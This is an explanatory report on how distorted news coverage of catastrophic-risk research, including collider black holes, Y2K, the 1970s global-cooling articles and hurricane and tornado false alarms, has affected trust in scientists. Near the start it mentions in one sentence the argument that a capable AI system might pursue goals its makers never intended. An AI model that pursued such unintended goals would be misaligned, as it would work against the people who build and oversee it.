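# How distorted coverage of catastrophic-risk research has affected scientific credibility

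## What distorted coverage is and how credibility is measured

Distorted coverage of catastrophic-risk research is reporting that misstates how likely a scientist said a disaster was, under what conditions or by what date it could happen, or who made the claim. It can amplify a danger, making it look larger or more certain than the original claim did, or attenuate it, making it look smaller or more settled than the evidence allowed. Commentators often assume that the public blames researchers for the distorted version and believes them less the next time. Four cases offer evidence on whether this has happened.

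Physicists set upper limits on the chance that a particle collider could create a black hole or another object that would destroy the Earth, and some reports presented those limits as the chance itself. Programmers warned that software storing years as two digits would misread the year 2000 (the "Y2K" problem). Firms and governments repaired the software at great expense, and little broke. Virologists made a bird flu virus more transmissible in the laboratory, an example of gain-of-function research (work that gives an organism new or stronger properties). The dispute over such work resumed when people asked where COVID-19 came from. Early writers on AI risk argued that a very capable system might pursue goals its makers never intended, and coverage often illustrated the argument with killer robots.

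### The parts of a risk claim

The following sentence about a fictional volcano has five parts, and a reporter can change any of them without changing the rest: "A panel of volcanologists finds that, if the crater lake on Mount Orrin keeps rising and nobody drains it, the chance of a mudflow reaching the town by 2040 is at most 1 in 200."

| Part | Original | Amplified | Attenuated |
|---|---|---|---|
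| Event | a mudflow reaches the town | an eruption buries the town | muddy water reaches the valley |
| Probability | at most 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 | no chance |
| Conditions | the lake keeps rising and nobody drains it | none mentioned | only if the crater wall collapses as well |
| Date | by 2040 | this winter | in some distant century |
| Source | a panel of volcanologists | "scientists agree" | one worried geologist |

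The distortion in the probability row is the easiest to miss because the digits are still correct. The panel showed that the probability is at most 1 in 200, but the real chance might be one in a million. A story that leaves out "at most" presents this upper bound as an estimate.

When a headline drops the condition from a claim, the damage comes later. Suppose the council drains the lake and 2040 passes without a mudflow. This doesn't refute the panel's conditional claim, which didn't cover a drained lake. But the headline "Mudflow threatens town" looks like a false alarm, meaning a warning of a danger that was not there, when draining the lake may have averted a disaster. The tendency to conclude from a successful precaution that the danger was never serious is called the preparedness paradox, and it matters most for Y2K. If the headline also credits "scientists" instead of the panel, volcanologists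 who never saw the panel's report will have to answer for the apparent mistake.

Such changes are common in ordinary science coverage. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) paired about 800 findings from scientific papers with the versions that appeared in news stories and tweets, and asked annotators with a degree in the same or a related field to compare them. The level of certainty differed in 60% of the pairs and the causal relation in 54%. In 49%, the report was more general than the paper. Some reports weakened the certainty of a finding and others strengthened it. Of the findings that a paper stated as certain, 15% were reported as uncertain, while 13% of the uncertain ones were reported as certain.

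These totals are not fully reliable, though. Wührl and colleagues left out pairs in which the report nearly copied the paper, which raises the rates. Their annotators also agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.2 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the recorded changes are probably cases where two readers interpreted similar wording differently.

### How a claim grows or shrinks in public

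*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) gives the standard account of this process. It seeks to explain why some hazards that experts rate as minor set off enormous reactions, while others that experts take seriously, such as indoor radon or driving without a seat belt, leave people unmoved. It borrows a model from communications theory in which a source sends out a signal, and each transmitter strengthens some parts of it, weakens others, adds or deletes a few, and passes on what is in effect a new message. The paper's list of these transmitters, which it calls "stations", begins with the scientist who assesses and communicates the risk, and includes the news media, public agencies, activist groups and circles of friends.

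People at every station process information in much the same way. They filter the incoming signals, because nobody can attend to all of them, then decode the rest and draw inferences, often by rule of thumb. They attach values to the result, compare their reading with that of their peers, decide whether to tolerate the risk or do something about it, and then act. In this information-transfer stage, four things matter besides accuracy: how much coverage there is, how openly experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what its words call to mind ("dump", "mushroom cloud"). Heavy coverage can amplify a risk even when every story is accurate, and Kasperson and colleagues doubt that reassuring reports can undo frightening ones.

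The other stage is society's response. People react to an event partly because of what it suggests about the future. A train wreck that kills many may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families, because everyone understands trains, whereas a small accident at a nuclear reactor suggests that nobody is in control. Groups take up the issue, places and products become stigmatized, and the effects spread. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by over 25%.

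Kasperson and colleagues also list an erosion of public trust in institutions among the ripples, which brings credibility into their framework as a hypothesis. They gave examples to support what they called a fledgling framework, but did not measure trust before and after any event.

They also use "amplification" to mean both strengthening and weakening, and they deny that there is a "true" risk separate from a "distorted" one, since the public's response is part of what makes a risk large or small. In this report, distortion means a difference between what the scientist said and what the reader was told. This definition doesn't require a true risk, and it applies even if the scientist was wrong.

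A more damaging objection is that the social amplification framework does not give a coherent account of how media affect their audiences. *Social amplification of risk* (2001), a report funded by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, examined newspaper and television reporting of risk in the first half of 1999 and how lay people responded to it. It found that people weigh what the media tell them against personal experience and other knowledge, and concluded that the framework raises useful questions but does not coherently explain these effects. If the report is right, showing that coverage became more frightening does not show that anybody's beliefs changed.

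Coverage also rises and falls, in what the economist Anthony Downs called an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages (Downs (1972), *Up and down with ecology*). First, a problem exists and alarms some experts, but the public takes little notice. Second, a dramatic event alarms the public, though people are confident that society can fix the problem soon. Third, people gradually realise what fixing it would cost and who profits from leaving it alone. Fourth, interest declines because some people grow discouraged, some feel threatened and some are bored. Fifth, the issue gets little attention except for occasional revivals, though the agencies founded during the excitement usually carry on.

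Downs had in mind continuing social problems such as poverty, which harm a minority and are caused by arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. These problems are also dull to watch once any rioting ends. A hypothetical end of the world fits that description badly, but the model is still useful for interpreting a decline in coverage. Attention can collapse because readers are bored, even if their beliefs haven't changed, so a drop in the number of articles about a danger is not evidence that people stopped believing those who warned of it.

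### Exaggeration at the source

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, tried to find where the distortion commonly blamed on journalists enters health news. They collected 462 press releases on health-related research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the journal article behind each release and 668 resulting news stories. They coded all of these for three kinds of overstatement: advice more direct than the article gave, causal claims based on correlations, and conclusions about humans from work on animals, cells or simulations. They used the journal articles as the baseline, but articles overstate too, so the real rates are probably higher.

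Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the analysis on 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015.

| Overstatement | Year of releases | Releases that overstated | News that overstated, if the release did | News that overstated, if the release did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
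| Advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% | 0.7 |
| Causal claim | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% | 19.7 |
| Causal claim | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% | 23.7 |
| Animals to humans | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56.1 |
| Animals to humans | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% | 26.5 |

An odds ratio is easy to misread as "times more likely". The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For causal claims in 2011, the odds that a news story overstated were 81/19, or about 4.3, after an overstated release and 18/82, or about 0.22, after a sound one. The odds ratio is therefore roughly 20, although news stories were between four and five times as likely to overstate after an overstated release. The estimates are also imprecise. The odds ratio of 56 for animal research has a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 211.

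The result for causal claims replicated almost exactly. The one for advice disappeared, and Bratton and colleagues think the category was poor, because a press officer who adds a sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate counts as exaggerating. They attribute the fall in animal-to-human claims to an agreement by most of the universities to be open about their animal research. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton and colleagues, 2020) later reported a further improvement. Randomised trials have since tested what happens when press officers correct a release before sending it out.

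None of this proves that the press release caused the exaggerated story. A journalist who never opened the release could draw the same wrong conclusion from the journal article. Still, universities seldom issue a release without the scientist's approval, and Sumner and colleagues put most of the responsibility on the scientists.

Overstated press releases did not get significantly more coverage in either British sample, but the samples were too small to rule out a fair-sized increase. For causal claims in 2011, the difference was 7 percentage points, with an interval from −9 to +22. A Dutch study of 129 releases, which Bratton and colleagues cite, found that overstated ones were 1.5 times as likely to reach the news. Exaggeration therefore attracts less extra coverage than press officers might hope, and it may attract none.

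Newer work complicates earlier findings without overturning them. Eagle and Sherry (2026), in *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, scored the causal words in 61 releases about chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease linked to repeated blows to the head. Compared with the paper's abstract, the language was stronger in 39 releases and markedly more cautious in eight. Their method counts words without accounting for meaning, and the release with the worst score contained only one causal term.

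Newsrooms also add distortion of their own. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) used computational methods to compare news with the underlying papers, and found that press releases and science magazines stayed closer to the original findings than general news did. *Critical Gaps in Medical Research Reporting by Online News Media* found that medical news mostly conveyed conclusions accurately, but overstated them in every case where it disagreed with the research.

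Nearly all of these figures come from medicine and related sciences, and the rates may not apply to research on colliders or computer bugs. The filtering can begin before anyone writes a press release. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of ethylene dibromide, a fumigant that the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed in 1984. Amid public anxiety about food and groundwater, the agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol was another significant source.

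### Counting articles and judging them

Most studies of amplification track a single scare by searching news archives for its name. Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, call this the spotlight approach and object that it does not show how large the scare was relative to other news. They instead gathered 271,854 articles from 17 national US outlets between 2000 and 2021, each containing the word "risk" and at least one related word such as "harm" or "threat". Software sorted the articles into 32 topics based on which words tend to occur together. The researchers then removed seasonal patterns and long-term trends from the daily counts and looked for days with abnormally heavy coverage. A story counted as a "signal event" if it had at least two such days within a 30-day period, with at least 15 articles on each.

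Fourteen events met the criteria, and they received an average of 40 days of coverage, with a range of 2 to 169. The method also detected attenuation that looking only at heavily covered risks would miss. During 2020, COVID-19 crowded out coverage of other health risks, including the opioid crisis, because editors ran out of room and not because anyone had played those risks down.

Bryce and colleagues, however, measured the volume of coverage rather than its distortion, and accurate articles add to volume too. Rooke (2020), in *Changes to the amplification of risk information within the British press*, shows that coverage can be heavy and still become more careful. From 63,423 items published between 1985 and 2017, Rooke sampled 1,490 highly amplified stories and recorded whether they framed a risk as certain or uncertain. Between 1995 and 2004, coverage multiplied and certain framing was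 common. The following decade produced 45% of all the items, yet the lead of uncertain over certain framing grew from 16.6% to 48.9%, mainly because reporters had begun to quote academics in preference to pressure groups.

### What it would take to show that credibility changed

Credibility is a specific audience's willingness to believe a specific source on a specific subject. The people below Mount Orrin might trust the panel about mudflows but not about house prices. After lurid headlines, other volcanologists might think less of the panel while the town thinks more of it. Polls about "trust in science" don't separate these audiences, sources and subjects. Bratton and colleagues mention a finding by Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences that only 37% of British adults generally trust scientific evidence. If that figure fell to 30% next year, it would not show whether people had lost trust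 in virologists, physicists or nutritionists.

One way to measure credibility is to ask people how credible they find a claim. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), laypeople and experts rated scientific conclusions in different wordings. They took sweeping present-tense claims ("the drug reduces pain") to apply more widely than past-tense ones ("the drug reduced pain"), but found them less credible. This is some evidence that overstating a claim makes readers less likely to believe it when they read it. But these ratings measure the credibility of a claim, and readers can doubt a claim without thinking less of the scientist who made it.

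Another way to measure credibility is to watch what people do. Eagle and Sherry point to a burst of news about the side effects of statins, after which some patients with heart disease stopped taking the drug, often without consulting a doctor. Behaviour is harder to fake than a survey answer, but it doesn't show whose credibility changed, if anyone's. The patients may have lost faith in their doctors, or trusted them as before but become more afraid of muscle pain.

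Coverage can lower a source's credibility, raise it, or leave it unchanged, or it can shift trust from one source to another. People usually assume that credibility falls, and the best-known example is the cry-wolf effect, in which people lose trust in later warnings after earlier ones came to nothing. Credibility can rise if events confirm the warning or if the attention makes an obscure specialist into an authority. When trust shifts between sources, an average across all of them may show no change. British reporters described such a shift to Rooke. The government had assured the public that "mad cow disease" could not pass to humans, while some newspapers had maintained that it could. When ministers admitted the link, the papers felt vindicated and began to dispute official assurances on other subjects. In this case, the authorities had distorted the risk by playing it down, which is called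 attenuation. However, the account comes from the journalists, who had an interest in it, and it does not measure what readers thought.

To show that coverage caused any of these changes, a researcher needs measurements taken in the same way before and after the coverage, as well as a comparison group. Suppose 70% of people in the town trusted the panel in spring and 60% in autumn, after a summer of headlines. In a similar town that the headlines never reached, trust fell from 68% to 63%. The headlines can then account for about 5 points of the first town's 10-point fall, because the other 5 would probably have happened anyway. This estimate fails if something else affected only the first town, such as a scandal over the panel's funding.

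This design is hard to carry out with national news because almost everyone sees the headlines, and the few who don't differ from the rest in other ways. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning articles to readers. But these experiments measure how one article affects individual readers within a few hours, which may be a poor guide to how ten years of mocking coverage affects a profession.

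The choice of cases is a further difficulty. Writers on this subject usually choose black holes and Y2K because those stories are famous. Most research gets no coverage. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) found that mainstream outlets mentioned 3.3% of 20.9 million papers published between 2012 and 2019. The most-cited tenth of papers appeared 3.8 times as often as expected from their share of all papers, and the top 50 universities produced 21.3% of the papers but received 42.7% of the coverage. Fame among people who discuss risk is a further filter. Neither the start of CERN's large collider in 2008 nor the bird flu experiments of 2011 is among the 14 signal events that Bryce and colleagues identified, while five of the 14 concern COVID-19.

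Suppose the press distorts a hundred warnings and damages someone's reputation in only four cases. Writers will remember those four, which probably makes the damage look more common than it is. The bias could also work the other way, because a researcher whose credibility collapsed early enough would never have become famous. Remembered cases can therefore show how a distortion arises, but not how often distortion damages reputations. One well-measured case in which trust survived would be enough to refute the claim that distortion always destroys it.

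## Whether false alarms reduce trust in later warnings

The term "cry-wolf effect" covers three different changes that may follow a false alarm. When the next hurricane warning is issued, people may be less likely to believe the storm will come, to leave home, or to trust the governor as a source on hurricanes. Any of these changes can occur without the others. A resident may believe the forecast but stay because the house is brick, and a neighbour who distrusts the governor may still leave because the television weather map looks frightening. Studies that measure different changes can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same town.

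Meteorologists use "false alarm" more broadly than this report has so far, to mean any warning that isn't followed by the event it warned of, even if the danger was real. For example, if forecasters correctly give each of ten storms a one in ten chance of striking, nine will miss on average. The weather research below uses this broader sense.

### How much a quiet outcome should count against a source

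Suppose a resident of the town below Mount Orrin doesn't know whether the volcanologists' warnings are informed or empty. When the volcanologists issue a warning, the chance of a mudflow is 10% if their warnings are informed and zero if their warnings are empty. The resident thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. The volcanologists then issue a warning, and no mudflow comes.

Informed volcanologists would get this quiet outcome 90% of the time, and empty ones 100% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that they are informed:

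(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

Belief in the volcanologists has fallen from 50% to about 47%. Five quiet outcomes in a row would lower it to about 37%. A quiet outcome is only weak evidence against them, because it would usually follow a warning from either kind of source.

Suppose the local paper reported the 10% as 90%. The resident then thinks that informed volcanologists would get a quiet outcome only 10% of the time, so the calculation becomes 0.05 / 0.55, and the belief that they are informed falls to about 9% after a single quiet outcome. With accurate reporting, it would take 22 quiet outcomes to lower it that far. The exaggeration turned weak evidence against the volcanologists into strong evidence, although they never said 90% and the resident reasoned correctly.

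The model is crude because it leaves out the possibility that the newspaper got the number wrong. A reader who considered that would blame the volcanologists less. The model also assumes that nobody drained the lake. Draining it would make a quiet outcome certain with either kind of source, so belief would stay at 50%. People don't always reason this way, and polls on Y2K reversed once the date passed.

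### How many false alarms are worth raising

Whether to act on a warning depends on costs as well as belief. Katja Grace, an AI researcher whom people have asked whether those worried about AI "cried wolf" over earlier models, objects to the idea that a single unfulfilled warning should be embarrassing. If a wolf would do 100 times as much damage as an alarm costs, up to 99 false alarms can be worth raising to stop one real attack. Warnings are usually about very bad events, so people should often give them while the probability is still low, and most of those warnings will come to nothing. (The boy in the fable is a poor model for this, because he lied.)

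One reply is that the warner and the neighbours may face different ratios. The shepherd could lose a flock, while the neighbours have to stop work and run up a hill to save somebody else's sheep. If the ratio is 100 for the shepherd but only 10 for the neighbours, a twentieth false alarm may still make sense to the shepherd, but the neighbours will have stopped coming and nobody will answer the twenty-first, even if there is a wolf. Grace's figure of 99 therefore holds only if people keep responding.

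Distorted coverage can make people stop responding to warnings much sooner, even if they all agree on how bad the harm is relative to the precaution. Someone who considers the harm 100 times as bad as the precaution should act whenever the chance of harm is above 1%. In the Mount Orrin example, the chance of harm is 10% times the probability that the volcanologists are informed. After one accurately reported warning and a quiet outcome, it is 4.7%, and it would fall below 1% only after 21 quiet outcomes. But if the newspaper reported the first warning as 90% and the next one correctly as 10%, the chance is 0.9%, and the resident ignores the second warning.

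### What people did after hurricanes, tornadoes and floods

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered nearly identical coastal evacuations for Hurricane Bertha and then Hurricane Fran, but both came ashore in North Carolina. Less than two weeks after Fran, Dow and the geographer Susan Cutter surveyed 128 people in Hilton Head and 143 in Myrtle Beach at the entrances of large shops (Dow 1998, *Crying Wolf*).

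Evacuation rose from 42% for Hurricane Bertha to 60% for Hurricane Fran, which suggests that the first evacuation did not make people less willing to leave. Fran was the stronger storm, which may have hidden some reluctance, but 76% of people made the same choice both times. When interviewers asked about the next hurricane, 21% said they would stay, and only a few of those gave earlier false alarms as the reason. Most of the 21% had stayed for both Bertha and Fran and thought their homes were safe.

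Between 15% and 18% of respondents named the Weather Channel as the most reliable source, compared with 6% to 8% for the governor's office. Dow concluded that false alarms had only a minor effect on decisions to evacuate, but that officials had lost a significant amount of credibility. The survey has no measurement from before Bertha, so it can't show that the false alarms caused this loss. Residents might have preferred a channel that showed them the storm's track even if every evacuation order had been right.

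Tornadoes provide more data, because about three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties between 1986 and 2004 across areas of the United States with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher ratios, even after the study accounted for the frequency and intensity of tornadoes and the length of advance warning. This is the strongest field evidence that false alarms lead to deaths, because it uses casualties rather than interview answers. But the study had no data on whether the victims had ignored a warning, and areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the model didn't include.

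Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, came to a different conclusion. They surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States in 2016 and matched the answers to warning records for each respondent's county. On average, respondents thought 39% of local tornado warnings were false alarms, but the actual figure was about 87%, and there was practically no correlation between people's estimates and the actual rates in their counties. Neither the actual rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people reported taking protective action, such as sheltering. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report taking such action, with the odds rising by about 1% for each percentage point increase in their estimate.

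That last result is strange, and the question may not have measured what the researchers intended. People who thought false alarms were common were no less likely to call the warnings accurate, which makes little sense if they understood both questions as a meteorologist would. The null result for the true false-alarm ratio is also weak evidence, because its standard errors are so large that moving from a county with no false alarms to one where every warning was a false alarm could roughly halve the odds of taking action or quadruple them. Lim and colleagues therefore found no clear evidence of a cry-wolf effect in behaviour, but they could have missed a substantial one.

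Their respondents also described how a false alarm would affect them. While 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, 44% said they would be more critical of them and 55% said they would look for more information before acting. Many must have given more than one of these answers, so a person can trust a warning less and still take shelter. The main emotions after a false alarm were relief and gratitude, and anger did not increase.

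Earlier surveys that Lim and colleagues review had found more of an effect. Trainor and colleagues surveyed 804 people in counties with recent tornado warnings and reported in 2015 that people took less protective action where the actual false-alarm ratio was higher. But the actual ratio did not predict the ratio people perceived. Either people respond to a pattern they can't describe to an interviewer, or something else about those counties explains the difference. Ripberger and colleagues reported the same year that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service and people's intention to respond to future warnings. A forecaster who issues fewer warnings to protect a reputation may therefore damage it by missing more tornadoes.

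Recent evidence from Japan is mixed. Matsuda, Kotani and Onishi (2025), in *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, surveyed 419 residents of Chiba Prefecture about a heavy rain warning in 2023. They compared people who had thought false alarms were common with otherwise similar people who had not, and found no significant difference in any type of protective action. But in the 2018 floods, municipalities with more frequent false alarms tended to have more casualties and greater economic losses. In the United States, casualty records also suggest a cry-wolf effect, while survey results are mixed.

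The public doesn't share forecasters' definition of a false alarm. In a 2026 survey of 997 people in Kyushu, *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, most respondents counted a warning as correct if the river reached a hazardous level, whether or not it overflowed. A near miss that official statistics count as a false alarm may have increased these people's confidence in warnings.

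### What false alarms did in experiments

Experimenters can remove the differences between places by controlling who receives false alarms. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened people with painful shocks and then cancelled the shocks. His 1984 book on false alarms made the cry-wolf effect a research subject. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, Breznitz found that every false alarm made the warning system seem less trustworthy.

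LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested behaviour as well as trust. Student participants played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Each night they could pay $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. At these prices it pays to salt whenever the chance of freezing is at least 20%. A computer program advised them whether to salt, and the researchers varied the chance of freezing at which it recommended salting. Lowering this threshold produced more false alarms but fewer missed freezes. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the full results for the 354 participants in the analysis, including a control group that received no advice.

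| Chance of freezing needed for a warning | Warnings in 60 nights | False alarms | Missed freezes | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The compliance figure compares how often participants followed the program's advice with how often people who received no advice made the same choice. A value of 1.00 means the advice had no influence. Trust showed a cry-wolf effect, rising as false alarms became rarer, but by less than half a point on a six-point scale. Compliance also rose, then fell sharply at the highest threshold, where participants expressed the most trust in the program but ignored its advice. LeClerc suggests that the 11 missed freezes may have caused the drop.

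Showing some participants the probability of freezing beside the advice helped more than reducing false alarms. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. At the 20% threshold, showing the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost of a night from $1,050 to $991. Trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83, but this difference was only marginally significant. These results fit the Mount Orrin calculation. A participant who knows that a warning meant a 20% chance of freezing has little reason to trust the program less after a mild night, while one who sees only the instruction to salt the roads may take it as a prediction.

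But the experiment covers only a narrow range. Even in the best condition, more than half of the warnings were false, so the results can't show what happens when a reliable source begins to issue false alarms. In a related experiment, LeClerc gave some participants a run of inaccurate forecasts followed by better ones, and their trust did not recover.

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports a similar test, run online with members of the British public. In each of ten "seasons", participants had 500 points and could spend some of them on protection against an extreme climate. They always saw the probability of that extreme, along with a warning if it was 60% or higher. One group received accurate forecasts, with 28% of warnings expected to be false. A second group received forecasts that exaggerated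 the danger, which raised the expected share of false warnings to about 57%.

The second group spent less on protection when a warning came, but no less when there wasn't one. Participants whose forecasts tended to miss extreme seasons spent more in both situations. These effects were small compared with that of the stated probability, and people still spent more when the forecast gave a higher figure. The second group had, in effect, read amplified reports of the true risk for nine seasons. They had become more reluctant to act on warnings but still used the forecasts.

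### Why weather warnings may be a poor guide to global risks

Together, these studies suggest that false alarms have a modest effect on what people do and possibly a larger one on what they think of the source. It is doubtful how far this applies to warnings about a particle collider or a pandemic. People in the southeastern United States hear tornado warnings every year, and some come true. They can check the sky or the television and protect themselves by going downstairs. Someone who reads that a physics experiment might destroy the Earth has no such checks and can do nothing about it alone. No one would survive to remember a correct warning of human extinction, so people will only ever see such warnings fail to come true, however large the risk was.

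JungKyu Rhys Lim, who led the 2019 tornado surveys, told Nautilus that the way people respond to tornado warnings where tornadoes are familiar may not be a good guide to how they would respond to an unprecedented dam breach. The example was Carnation, Washington, a town of about 2,000 people below a 200-foot dam. In July 2020 a maintenance crew accidentally set off the siren, and a recorded voice announced that the dam had failed. Residents fled or waited to drown. Seven more false alarms followed within four years. Each time the siren sounded, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming.

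This looks like a much stronger cry-wolf effect than the tornado surveys found. But it is one official's account of one town, and the alarms were malfunctions that sounded when no water was rising. In terms of the Mount Orrin example, residents had learned that the source gave no information about the danger. A scientist who honestly warns of a 10% risk is in a different position, unless the press reports the warning as an announcement that the dam has failed.

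A false alarm about something rare can also make people more careful. The director of Carnation's senior centre told Nautilus that the staff now understood the evacuation procedure better. After Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned of an incoming ballistic missile in January 2018, at least one person told researchers that they could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be better prepared for the next alert.

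### How "global cooling" became an argument against climate science

Warnings about global risks also stay in circulation longer than local ones. Few people will quote a mistaken tornado warning 30 years later, but old magazine articles about a coming ice age have long been cited as evidence against climate scientists.

The articles had some basis. Average global temperature had been falling since the 1940s, mainly because of changes in the northern hemisphere, and severe winters in 1972 and 1973 brought the trend to public attention. In 1973 *Science Digest* told readers to prepare for another ice age "soon", which it explained meant in 200 to 2,000 years. *Time* suggested in 1974 that strange weather might be an early sign of an ice age, but the only named scientist who made a projection in the article thought the cooling might be temporary. *Newsweek*'s "The cooling world" (1975), the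 most famous of these pieces, quoted four scientists by name, none of whom offered a forecast.

In *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008) searched journal archives for papers from 1965 to 1979 that bore on temperature over the following decades or century. They found 7 papers that pointed towards cooling, 44 that pointed towards warming and 20 that were neutral. By the end of 1983, other papers had cited the warming group 2,043 times and the cooling group 325 times. In 1977, after another harsh winter, a survey of 24 eminent climatologists also found that they tended to expect slight warming.

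The count has weaknesses. Peterson and colleagues classified the papers themselves, and they counted a paper as "warming" if it calculated the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, even if it made no prediction for a particular year. They also added papers from reference lists, so nobody can reproduce the search exactly. But the margin was six to one, so reclassifying many of the papers would not reverse it. The count refutes the claim that scientists agreed on cooling, which takes less evidence than showing that they already agreed on warming.

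Scientists' own statements about cooling came with conditions and dates. In 1971 Rasool and Schneider calculated that a fourfold increase in airborne particles could trigger an ice age, and critics soon showed that they had overestimated the cooling. In 1976 Hays and colleagues linked past ice ages to changes in the Earth's orbit and projected a trend towards glaciation over the next several thousand years. They stated that this forecast left out the effects of burning fossil fuels.

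Later writers dropped these qualifications and attributed the prediction to scientists in general. In a 1999 book, the sociologist Anthony Giddens wrote that global cooling had been the orthodox scientific opinion about 25 years earlier. A character in Michael Crichton's 2004 novel *State of Fear* says that all the climate scientists of the 1970s believed an ice age was coming. In the *Washington Post* in 2003, the former US energy secretary James Schlesinger quoted a 1972 National Science Board report in which the board wrote that the present warm period should be ending. The quotation left out the report's date for the next glacial age, "some 20,000 years from now". It also left out the next sentence, in which the board wrote that human interference had possibly, or even probably, already put the climate on a different path. Senator James Inhofe repeated the shortened version on the Senate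 floor.

According to Peterson and colleagues, the ice-age story is used to present current research on warming as a "flip-flop". This argument has the same structure as the resident's reasoning about the misreported 90%. If climatologists as a body had confidently predicted an imminent ice age, its failure to arrive would be a good reason to doubt them, but the prediction came mostly from headlines.

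This case shows that people can use distorted coverage against a field decades later, but not that doing so lowers the field's credibility. Peterson and colleagues collected examples of the argument but did not measure its effect. Some of those who repeat it may have already doubted global warming before they found the *Newsweek* article. The case also differs from the cry-wolf effect in Carnation, where the same people heard every siren, because many of those who now hear about the ice age scare are too young to have read the original stories. People have kept making the argument despite corrections. Kirtley (2018) was still answering it in *The 1970s Global Cooling Zombie Myth*, ten years after the count appeared.

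## Collider black holes: when an upper limit on risk is reported as a probability

The ice-age story credited scientists in general with a forecast that few of them had made. By contrast, almost every physicist who publicly discussed the danger from particle colliders, which smash particles together at close to the speed of light, denied it. Their credibility therefore rested on a reassurance, so they wouldn't be embarrassed if nothing happened. But they could still lose trust if they claimed more certainty than they had, or if readers mistook a careful denial for an admission.

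Two machines were involved. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island collides gold nuclei and began experiments in 2000. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, mostly collides protons and first ran in 2008.

### From a letters page to the courts

In March 1999, *Scientific American* described the physics that RHIC would explore, and some readers were frightened by the idea of recreating matter last seen just after the Big Bang. One of them, Walter Wagner, asked whether anyone was certain that the machine couldn't make a miniature black hole. The magazine printed his question in July with an answer from the physicist Frank Wilczek, who later won a Nobel Prize. Wilczek called the black hole scenario incredible, but added that RHIC might produce "strangelets", specks of a hypothetical form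 of matter, though he said a disaster from those was not plausible either. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, doubts that this comforted many non-scientists.

On 18 July the London *Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". Kapusta, a nuclear physicist, thought the article itself was fairly calm. It contained nothing that physicists hadn't already discussed in print, but it called the first injection of particles a "test-firing", which made RHIC sound like a weapon. It ended by quoting the physicist John Nelson as saying that any risk was astonishingly unlikely but that he had no proof there was none. When Kapusta repeated the remark in an after-dinner talk on a Danube cruise in 2005, Nelson, who was aboard, shouted that he had been misquoted.

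Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. According to the law professor Eric Johnson, who wrote the fullest history of the dispute, the reviewers reported in September 1999 that established physics firmly excluded a catastrophe, and media interest faded (Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*). The reviewers also wrote that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole.

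That assurance lasted two years, until two groups of theorists calculated in 2001 that the LHC might make black holes, perhaps one every second, if space has extra, hidden dimensions. CERN commissioned a new study, which concluded in 2003 that any such black holes would evaporate at once. The physicists had changed their reason for saying the machines were safe, and they later changed it again.

The scare returned to television in May 2007, when the BBC's science series *Horizon* opened a programme about the LHC by claiming that the collider might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. In *Fears over factoids* (2007), the particle physicist Frank Close found the rest of the documentary fairly measured. But the producers also used the black hole in their publicity, and the programme's website gave the chance of catastrophe as 1 in 50 million and invited the public to vote on whether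 to switch the machine on.

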